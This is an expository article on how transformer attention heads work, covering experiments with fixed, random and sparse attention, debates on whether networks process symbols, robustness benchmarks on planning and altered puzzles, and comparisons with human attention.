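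Hassid and colleagues studied BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, each in two sizes. They left the models' parameters unchanged and trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the internal states. When they replaced the attention patterns in every head with average patterns, scores on six English tasks fell by 8% on average. When they replaced the patterns only in the half of the heads that seemed to depend least on the text, scores fell little overall, and some improved.

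The results for the smaller RoBERTa show how much the tasks differ. The tasks have different measures, but 1 is a perfect score on all of them.

| Task | Original attention | Average patterns | Each token attends only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Is a film review positive? | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
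| Do two sentences mean the same? | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Which words are names? | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| What part of speech is each word? | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Several scores in the last column remain high even though the heads move no information between positions. These tasks need little selection, because most words have the same part of speech wherever they occur, and a few words often reveal whether a review is positive. For tasks about whole texts, the probe also combines the states of all the tokens, so it can gather information that the heads did not. Averaging the scores obscures a drop of about a third on judging grammar, which often depends on how particular words relate to each other.

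The fixed patterns help explain why many heads could be replaced. In about 90% of the patterns, each token attended mostly to itself or its neighbours, and about 40% put most of their weight on BERT-style special tokens.

Models that performed better with their original attention lost more performance when it became fixed. Hassid and colleagues suggest that these models may do better partly because they use attention better. This is plausible, but the comparison includes only six models from three families, which also differ in other ways.

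The models' performance fell more when they had to predict hidden words than it did on the classification tasks. Hassid and colleagues think this is because the models specialised in word prediction during training, which may make them less able to adapt. They compared them with ELECTRA, which was trained to spot replaced words instead. ELECTRA's log perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 0.44, compared with 1 to 1.5 for the other models. But ELECTRA was much worse at predicting hidden words to begin with, so its performance had less room to fall. Another possible explanation is that word prediction needs more selection than the classification tasks do.

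### Fixed patterns in models that generate text

In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) trained language models with 500 million parameters from scratch. In two versions, the queries and keys came from a fixed input, either random vectors or one passage of text, so the attention patterns were also fixed. In a third, they came from the current text's original token vectors, before any layer had added context. A fourth had no attention.

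| Source of the attention pattern | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on WikiText | Accuracy on LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 51.9% | 38.1 | 22.9% |
| Fixed random vectors | 48.0% | 84.8 | 1.3% |
| One fixed passage | 50.0% | 79.1 | 1.4% |
| Token vectors of the current text | 49.4% | 79.9 | 3.3% |
| No attention | 40.0% | 993.5 | 0% |

A perplexity of 38 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 38 equally likely tokens. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, which usually depends on text before the final sentence.

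Fixed attention scores almost as well as standard attention on the seven tasks, but random guessing scores 39.9%, and the standard model is only 12 points above that. The loss is much larger on the other two measures, where perplexity doubles and accuracy on LAMBADA falls to nearly zero.

In the third version, attention weights depend on the text, but heads can match only token identities and positions. An ordinary induction head therefore can't form, because it matches features such as "follows Dana". The model's low score on LAMBADA suggests that attention weights need to depend on features computed by earlier layers, not just on the text.

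Most layers don't need standard attention. When Xue and colleagues used fixed attention in every other layer and standard attention in the rest, both perplexity and accuracy on LAMBADA were close to normal. Perplexity was 38.5 with the fixed passage and 39.3 with random vectors, and accuracy was 20.3% and 22.0%. When only the last layer had standard attention and the others used random vectors, the model did about as well as the standard one on most measures, but its accuracy on LAMBADA fell to zero.

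These models were trained from scratch, so the layers with standard attention could learn to do the selection for the whole model. The result therefore doesn't show that half the layers of an ordinary language model make no use of selection.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, avoided this problem by changing pretrained models without further training. They asked models with six or seven billion parameters for the capitals of countries and, at a chosen layer, replaced the states of all earlier tokens with random vectors. This made no difference in roughly the top 30% of layers, but in lower layers accuracy fell almost to chance.

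They also replaced the states for "Italy" with those for "France". The models answered "Paris" when the replacement was made at layers up to a certain point, but still answered "Rome" when it was made later. By then, the models had apparently already retrieved the relevant information from "Italy", so later layers no longer depended on it.

The result varied with the task and the model. On sums with single-digit numbers, a model trained for mathematics tolerated random vectors only in the top 10% of layers. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz skipped attention from a given layer upwards, this model's accuracy was at chance level whichever layer they started from. Mistral-7B, one of the three models they tested on questions about a passage, tolerated almost no changes before the last few layers.

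### Random matrices and random weights

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, asked whether a transformer needs trained query and key matrices. Their Frozen-QK model keeps these matrices at their random starting values and trains everything else. Its attention scores still depend on the text because the model multiplies the random matrices by the residual stream.

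A model can learn to match features in this way by adapting the features to the matrices. Suppose a head has the frozen matrix

$$W_{QK}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and the residual stream represents "Dana" as (1, 0) and "Otto" as (0, 1). The matrix gives a high score when the query position has one component and the key position has the other. Training can't change that, but it can make an earlier head write the mark "follows Dana" as (0, 1) and "follows Otto" as (1, 0). A query for "Dana" then scores 1 with its own mark and 0 with the other. The matrices are random, but the resulting attention patterns are still learned.

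A second design, MixiT, fixes the attention weights themselves at random values, which are the same for every text. Each position keeps its own vector and adds a mixture of the others using those weights. Dong and colleagues trained both designs and a standard transformer on the same tasks.

| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a paired value | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
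| Repeated induction | 100% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition modulo 599 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking for balanced brackets | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Sentiment of reviews | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| WikiText (log perplexity, lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| FineWeb-Edu (log perplexity, lower is better) | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

In the retrieval task, the model reads up to 30 random pairs, then sees the first member of one pair and has to give the second. Choosing at random among the listed second members would be right about 13% of the time, since some lists are short, so MixiT does no better than guessing. In repeated induction, the model finds the token that followed the last earlier occurrence of the current token, then repeats the step with the token it found. Starting from the last letter of "adcada", the first step gives "d"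 and the second gives "c".

MixiT's attention fails on these tasks because the position of the relevant token changes from text to text, but in the addition tasks the digits or numbers that belong together are always in the same places. The small network without attention that passed Li and Webb's role-swap test had the same advantage. Balanced brackets of a single type require little more than counting, and sentiment depends largely on which words occur. MixiT's best models for ten-digit addition and brackets had 64 heads, each with its own random mixture, which gave the feed-forward layers many combinations to use.

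The difference between Frozen-QK and MixiT is good evidence that input dependence matters. Neither has trained query and key matrices, but only Frozen-QK can attend to different positions in different texts. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because MixiT also drops softmax, allows negative weights and represents position differently. But Xue and colleagues' models with fixed attention patterns kept softmax and also failed on LAMBADA.

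Dong and colleagues describe Frozen-QK as competitive at language modelling. Its perplexity on FineWeb-Edu was about 12% higher than the standard model's, which fits that description, but on WikiText it was about a third higher, so training the query and key matrices still makes a considerable difference. MixiT's perplexity was more than 2.5 times the standard model's on both datasets. All these models were small, with at most 12 layers.

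Dong and colleagues also report that Frozen-QK forms induction heads, and show the attention patterns of two heads as an example. They did not ablate these heads, but the model could hardly get 97% of random pairs right without some general way of matching tokens.

With enough heads, a single layer with frozen random query and key matrices can provably approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on the current and earlier inputs. The proof shows that a suitable model exists, but not that training will find it. MixiT's attention step is linear in the residual stream, so the model's nonlinearity must come mainly from feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

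Another experiment tested memorisation instead of retrieval from the text. The models had to memorise about 262,000 random associations, more than some of them could store. The standard model learned all of them, Frozen-QK learned 69% and MixiT learned 67%. A model with frozen feed-forward layers learned only 19%, partly because it had about half as many trainable parameters, but the same design retrieved pairs from the text with 100% accuracy. Input-dependent attention is therefore much more important for using the current text than for storing facts.

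These results show what a transformer can learn without trained query and key matrices, but not what those matrices do in a model that has them, because a model with a different design may learn a different solution. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, for example, models with a copying component copy random sequences better than ordinary models, despite having fewer induction heads.

### Removing almost all connections

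Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, kept attention both learned and dependent on the text but removed most of its connections. They gave a pretrained model a gate $g_{ij}$ for each pair of positions in every head and continued training it. With $a_{ij}$ for the usual attention weight, the head's output at position $i$ becomes

$$h_i=\sum_j g_{ij}\,a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad P(g_{ij}=1)=\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j).$$

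A gate is open (1) or closed (0). The function $\sigma$ turns the match between query and key into the probability that the gate is open. Training is designed to minimise the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss at or below a set target. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is below the target and decreases when it is above.

| Model | Connections left | Loss before | Loss after |
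|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.22% | 3.48 | about 3.50 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.44% | 2.25 | about 2.29 |

In GPT-2, this leaves roughly five to nine connections per head for each 64-token text, so most positions in a typical head attend to nothing.

The small change in loss may understate the harm from removing connections, because the sparse models received a lot of extra training that the originals didn't. The average could also hide large errors on a few tokens. If 1% of tokens accounted for OLMo's whole increase of 0.04, the sparse model would give the correct token a probability about 55 times lower than the original did in those cases.

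Draye and colleagues addressed both concerns in a preliminary test. They gave a dense and a sparse version of Llama 3.2 1B the same extra training on texts of up to 8,192 tokens, then had each find a planted piece of information in a long text, which depends heavily on selection. On two such tasks, the dense version scored 91.8% and 92.5%, and the sparse version, with about 0.4% as many connections, scored 91.9% and 92.2%.

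Attention can thus be extremely sparse without much loss, but selection still matters. The gates depend on the queries and keys, so the model opens different connections for different texts. When Xue and colleagues kept all the connections but fixed the attention patterns, perplexity doubled. The models and training differ, so the sizes of the two effects are not directly comparable. Together, the results suggest that a model needs only a small number of connections, provided it can select different ones for each text.

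The share of open connections also understates how much of the text affects a head, because the model computes softmax over all available positions before it applies the gates. If three positions have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and only the first gate is open, the head copies the first value with a weight of 0.6. The head does not use the values at the other two positions, but their scores still affect that weight.

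Closing its gates also lets a head do nothing without an attention sink. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the start token was substantial only in the first three layers and almost zero from layer 5 on, whereas in the original it stayed high in later layers.

Draye and colleagues then tested whether the sparse models are easier to explain. They ranked heads by activation patching and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. To copy a sequence of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse version needed 9. Across their main tasks, the sparse GPT-2 and OLMo models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

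The reduction in connections is partly built in, since a closed connection can't contribute to any answer. The smaller number of heads is better evidence of simpler circuits, because the training penalised connections, not heads.

They also examined a prompt about the opposite of "large". In the sparse GPT-2, five heads accounted for 80% of the link between features for "large" and the answer "small", compared with more than 40 heads in the original model. "Opposite" features helped determine where heads attended, as Kamath and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they mainly affected the keys in the sparse GPT-2 and the queries in Haiku.

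The simpler circuits use some different heads and connections, so they are not just the original circuits with unimportant parts removed. On two tasks, 40 to 50% of the most important heads were the same in the sparse and original GPT-2. Individual connections overlapped by only 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly paired heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the main limitation of this approach. A circuit found in the sparse model may not exist in the original, so researchers would have to test it there with separate interventions.

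## How far the likeness to symbols and to human attention goes

Some researchers compare what attention heads do to symbol processing, the kind of operation that a logician or a conventional computer performs on structured expressions. The word "attention" also suggests a likeness to how people concentrate on one thing among many. Testing either comparison requires defining what would count as a match.

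### What symbol processing requires

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 critique of neural networks as models of the mind, gives the classic definition of symbolic processing, which has two conditions. First, a complex representation must have parts, as the expression "A&B" contains "A", and its meaning must depend on those parts and their arrangement. Second, operations must apply to a representation because of its form. Their example is a machine that writes P whenever P&Q appears on its tape. Because P and Q can stand for any expression, the machine derives "A" from "A&B" in the same way that it derives "A or B or C" from "(A or B or C) & (D or E or F)".

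Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast this machine with a network in which activity in a node labelled "A&B" causes activity in a node labelled "A". The network makes the same inference, but its "A&B" node has no parts, and the connection does not help it infer C from C&D. The skip-trigrams of one-layer transformers are similar, since each links particular tokens.

They also argue that human thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can understand "cats chase dogs". A system that builds both sentences from the same parts has this ability automatically, whereas a network could learn one sentence without the other. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the psychologist Gary Marcus similarly argued that the mind needs variables that can take any value and operations that treat all values alike. A rule such as "repeat the word" should work as well for an invented word as for a familiar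 one. This requirement is close to the definition of structured computation used so far.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a classical, symbol-processing system, but denied that it would then be an alternative to one. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma in which a network either fails to explain the systematicity of thought or explains it by implementing the classical system it was supposed to replace. Symbol-like operations in a transformer would therefore not refute Fodor and Pylyshyn.

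Attention heads meet these conditions only in part. An induction head applies the same operation to any token, as the second condition requires. The role-based heads in Llama 3 70B work with something like variables, although their outputs keep some information about the particular tokens. But the experiments on roles mostly used single words or tokens as fillers, so they don't show whether a head can treat a whole clause as the filler of a role, as the classical machine does with "A or B or C".

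### How a vector can hold roles and fillers

A network stores a sentence as a list of numbers, and it is not obvious how such a list could have parts. Adding up word vectors loses the order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same sum. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks solve this problem with tensor product representations, which give every role a vector as well:

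$$E=W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

Here $f_i$ is the vector of a filler, such as "cats", and $r_i$ is the vector of its role, such as subject. The tensor product $\otimes$ multiplies every component of one vector by every component of the other. $W$ and $b$ map the result into the network's vector space.

In a simple case, the numbers 1 and 3 represent the letters A and C, and the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) represent the roles "first" and "second". The pair CA becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), and AC becomes (1, 3). Without the roles, both pairs would add up to 4.

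McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to a network's internal representations, replaced those representations with the equation's output, and checked whether the network behaved the same. In seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, the approximation was close and behaviour changed little.

Because a good fit alone doesn't show that a model uses the structure, the researchers also edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", moving "clever" from the subject to the object. The model then behaved as if its input were "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". They also fitted the equation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. The equation could not have predicted the vector for "scientist" as subject if the models stored an unrelated vector for every pair of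 word and role.

These results partly meet both of Fodor and Pylyshyn's conditions. The parts are added together instead of being stored side by side, but a linear calculation can recover them, at least approximately. The edit also shows that the structure affects behaviour, which Fodor and Pylyshyn explicitly require.

The results are weaker evidence about attention, because they concern what a network represents, not which component built the representation. McCoy and colleagues found the same kind of structure in recurrent networks and plain feed-forward networks that they trained on lists. This fits Li and Webb's finding that a network without attention can learn role-based solutions to short tasks.

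### The stochastic parrots dispute

The best-known case against language models in public debate is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper calls a language model a stochastic parrot, a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how they combine and without reference to meaning.

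Bender and colleagues argue that language pairs form with meaning, but the training text contains only form, so the model has no access to what the words refer to or to anyone's intention in using them. On their account, readers see coherence because they are used to interpreting text as the expression of someone's thoughts. They also report that models of the time did well on tests of language understanding, but that careful changes to the test data showed the models had relied on accidental cues.

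Research on attention heads hardly bears on the conceptual argument about whether a model understands anything. An induction head works even on sequences of random tokens, which have no meaning, so a critic could accept everything known about induction heads and still deny that the model understands.

However, "haphazardly stitching together" is the wrong description of how some heads work. An induction head follows a definite procedure, even on random sequences that almost certainly never occurred in training. The model's output also goes beyond familiar sentence patterns. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, a review of the debate about symbols, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) cite a finding that about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2 had a syntactic structure that no training sentence shared. They add that such models mostly follow the rules of syntax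 in new text, although they often get facts wrong.

### Where cognitive scientists now stand

Griffiths and colleagues argue that the traditional evidence no longer supports the conclusion that human minds use symbols. That evidence is that people combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce an endless variety of sentences and learn from few examples. Neural networks now do comparable things when researchers judge them by the same standards, so these abilities can't show that human minds work differently from networks.

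They still see a use for symbols. Following the neuroscientist David Marr, they distinguish the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses. Logic and grammar may describe the problem well, while networks give an increasingly complete account of the procedure, which only approximates the ideal solution. They add that networks seem to acquire these abilities only after training on material that symbolic systems produced, such as language, computer code and mathematics.

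McCoy and colleagues place more weight on structure inside the network. They argue that if systems learn to use symbols without being designed to, symbolic structure is probably important for intelligent behaviour. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* takes a more traditional connectionist view, in which networks are powerful because they can learn both regular and irregular structure. McCoy is an author of both papers, and the two positions are compatible because a network could solve a problem by building structures that only approximate the ideal ones.

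The remaining dispute is mostly about how good the approximation is. Griffiths and colleagues say that known circuits often break under changes that a person would find minor. The indirect-object circuit, for example, fails on small syntactic variations of its prompt.

### Planning with meaningless names

Many researchers test for structure without examining a model's internals, by changing features of a problem that shouldn't affect how to solve it. Planning problems suit this well because a program can check the answers. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models 360 new problems in a formal language that defines objects, possible actions and a goal. A delivery problem, for example, might involve loading a package onto a truck and driving it to another city. They then replaced every name, including those of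 the actions, with random strings. This change doesn't affect conventional planning programs.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 | 0% |

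Every language model fails the strictest standard, since the names made a difference to all of them. But a system that relied mainly on the meanings of words could hardly solve 231 of these problems without those meanings. The older GPT-3.5 solved none even with ordinary names, so results like these go out of date quickly.

Memory could still help, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it often recognised a familiar puzzle, such as the box-pushing game Sokoban, from its structure alone. It did so in four of the eight types of problem. In the four types it never recognised, it solved 134 problems with random strings and 141 without them, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

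Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning when the names were random, sometimes reaching the limit of 65,536 tokens. Its success therefore depended on a long series of steps, each of which could use the text written so far. That success shows that the whole system can solve the problem, but not that any attention head represents trucks and packages as interchangeable variables.

### Rewritten questions and altered puzzles

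In *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found that models did worse on questions about logic, family relations, number series and directions after the researchers rewrote them. Their benchmark has 1,108 questions. Without worked examples in the prompt, performance fell on average by 47% for GPT-4o, 27% for GPT-5 and 22% for o4-mini. They conclude that the models process questions without deep understanding.

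However, many of the rewrites change more than the surface. One turns a walk with two stages into a walk with six, which adds more chances for error. Another replaces the numbers in a series with 32-character codes that hide the pattern.

Some of the rewrites are not equivalent to the originals. In an example about family relations, "C is the father of F" becomes a statement that C is the only son of F's grandfather, but if that is F's maternal grandfather, C is F's uncle. In one of the logic questions, "Humans are mammals" becomes a sentence that also implies that something exists that is not an animal. Two annotators checked the rewrites and agreed closely, but examples like these make it hard to know how much of the drop reflects a weakness in reasoning.

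Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, altered 25 well-known puzzles to make 149 variants for which the familiar solution is wrong. In one variant, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting any fur wet. The familiar answer is that the river is frozen, but the heat rules this out. A possible answer is that the dog has no fur.

This design is more informative because a model that recalls the familiar solution will give a specific wrong answer. The models solved nearly all the original puzzles, but on the variants OpenAI's o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that models often confidently repeated the memorised solution. o3, which reasons at length before answering, solved 48 variants that GPT-4o got wrong and missed only 3 that GPT-4o solved. The tests used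 models released by May 2025.

Models have also failed after simple changes of content. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which a model failed when the name "Linda" in a prompt was changed to "Bob", although the logic was the same. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) found less of this sensitivity in four models, using 4,473 tests made from 100 school mathematics problems. The models coped well with surface changes but did badly when the instructions conflicted or the problem rested on an impossible premise. Even the strongest model had these weaknesses.

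### What the failures suggest

At least three explanations could account for such failures. The model may represent roles only approximately, and less reliably when the content is unfamiliar. It may have a sound procedure that competes with a heuristic, such as recalling a known answer. Or it may have no general procedure.

The errors on the altered puzzles fit the competition explanation best, because the typical error is a specific familiar answer. In five smaller models, adding instructions such as not to use outside knowledge or make assumptions raised accuracy by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points. The instructions gave the models no new reasoning ability, so some of the errors must have come from how the models approached the puzzles.

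In the strongest models, the planning results look more like approximate roles, since replacing the names lowered performance but did not eliminate it. Random strings may also split into many tokens, which would make the problems longer and each name harder to track. GPT-4.1's score of zero would be consistent with missing structure, but the model had solved only 20 problems before the names were replaced, so a weak general procedure that became slightly less reliable might also have solved none.

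Syllogisms show why we can't choose between these explanations from behaviour alone. A syllogism can be valid but have an unbelievable conclusion, as in "All mammals can walk, whales are mammals, so whales can walk", or invalid but have a believable one, as in "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers". *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition that used 960 syllogisms, balanced so that believability did not predict validity. Systems lost points if believability affected their answers.

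Suppose a model's structured procedure adds 2 to the score of the right answer, relative to the wrong one, and a separate heuristic adds 1.5 when the right answer agrees with common beliefs and subtracts 1.5 when it doesn't. After softmax, the model gives the right answer a probability of 97% in the first case and 62% in the second. A different model with only one procedure, which adds 3.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, would give the same probabilities.

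An intervention could distinguish the two models. Removing the heuristic from the first would bring both probabilities to 88%, but the second has no separate heuristic to remove. "FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11" cites internal evidence that attention heads encoding beliefs contaminate a reasoning circuit, which resembles the first model.

Finding a heuristic in a model doesn't show that the model lacks structured computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku can apparently check a simple sum without computing it, yet it also performs ordinary induction. How much a model relies on each may depend on training, since Li and Webb found that their small models relied on shortcuts when each word had only one role. A correct answer doesn't show which method a model used either, because memory, a shortcut and a general rule can all produce it.

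### People are not pure symbol processors either

People also let their beliefs influence their logical judgements. As *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, psychologists call this the content effect. People tend to accept an inference if they believe its conclusion and reject it if they don't, whether or not it is valid. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites studies that found similar effects in language models, on syllogisms and on the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule.

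Griffiths and colleagues use this likeness to argue that perfect rule-following is the wrong standard. If a content effect proved that a system had no structured procedures, it would prove the same about people. They note that networks trained to behave symbolically sometimes predict people's answers better than purely symbolic models do, because they also reproduce human deviations from the rules.

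This reply shows that content effects don't imply missing structure, but it doesn't show that models and people make such errors for the same reason. Some failures of language models also look unlike human ones. Griffiths and colleagues mention that changing the capitalisation, spelling or tone of a dangerous request can lead a model to respond unsafely. Models also learn from trillions of words, compared with an estimated 10 million to 100 million for a human learner.

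### What human attention does

In psychology, "attention" covers several abilities. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, identifies their common core as "the flexible control of limited computational resources".

In a typical experiment, people keep their eyes on the centre of a screen while a cue shows where a pattern will probably appear. They judge the pattern better when it appears in the cued place than when it appears elsewhere. Their eyes haven't moved, so the cue changes how the brain processes the image. An attention head functions similarly in that it can select different tokens from the same text if its query changes. The experiments that moved queries between prompts demonstrate this directly.

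Transformer attention is most like human attention when people look for a feature instead of a place. If someone searches for a blue X, neurons that represent blue respond more strongly across the whole visual field, and neurons that represent very different features respond less. Similarly, a transformer query applies to every available position at once, so a filter head's query for "fruit" can match fruits anywhere in a list.

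Some things, such as a single red shape among black ones, attract a person's attention whatever they are trying to do. The constant part of an attention head's query is a rough counterpart, because it favours the same features in any text. But objects stand out to people by contrasting with their surroundings, so a closer match is the unit that Jermyn and colleagues found, which attends to whatever breaks a pattern.

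Distractors also draw human and transformer attention for different reasons. People told to look at a target sometimes look at a distractor instead because it is conspicuous. A GPT-2 head attended to the word "twitter" in web addresses instead of its target because "twitter" matched the query better.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Human attention is selective partly because capacity is limited. The eyes can point at only one place at a time, and even when the eyes stay still, a person who concentrates on one location processes others less well. *Attention as Interpretable Information Processing in Machine Learning Systems* points out that machine learning systems don't necessarily have such limits.

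In standard attention, every head compares about 500,000 pairs of positions for a text of 1,000 tokens. The model has to compute every score before softmax can give any position a low weight, so ignoring a token saves no computation at this step. Softmax limits how much of each value the head can mix into its output, but not how many tokens the head compares. Different heads can also select different tokens at the same time, so a transformer has no single focus.

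Softmax weights sum to one, so giving one token more weight leaves less for the others. Lindsay describes a loosely similar process in the visual cortex, where attention is thought to act on circuits that scale each neuron's response by the activity of its neighbours. However, attention in the brain changes the neurons' responses, typically raising the firing rates of those that represent an attended location by 20 to 30%. When a transformer head gives a token little weight, the token's key and value stay the same, and another head in the same layer may still attend to it.

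The goals that guide human visual attention come partly from outside the visual system. Lindsay describes control signals from the prefrontal cortex that direct attention to places or features. In a transformer, an instruction such as "find the fruit" is part of the text and reaches the query through the same residual stream as everything else. The query resembles a goal only in that it determines what the head selects.

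Other meanings of "attention" have no clear counterpart in an attention head. Human attention includes alertness, which declines when people are tired or doing dull tasks and can be partly restored by rewards or novelty. But an attention head computes its weights with the same formula for every token. A large weight also doesn't imply awareness, although people often use "paying attention" to mean being aware of something.

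### Why selection is not understanding

When the filter heads select "peach", the model is using information about which words name fruits, but the selection alone doesn't show what the model understands. A spreadsheet can also select the fruits from a list if someone has labelled them, without understanding what fruit is. The heads do more than the spreadsheet, because the model learned the categories itself and can apply them to new lists.

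The answer also depends on what "understanding" means. Bender and colleagues require communicative intent and a connection between words and the world. Attention experiments can't establish either, because they examine only the operations a model performs on text. A weaker definition might require only that a model can use the same information for many purposes. The filter heads would then count as partial evidence, because their queries work across languages and list formats. But the model can count the fruits without these heads, so researchers would have to examine more than these heads to judge what it understands about the list.
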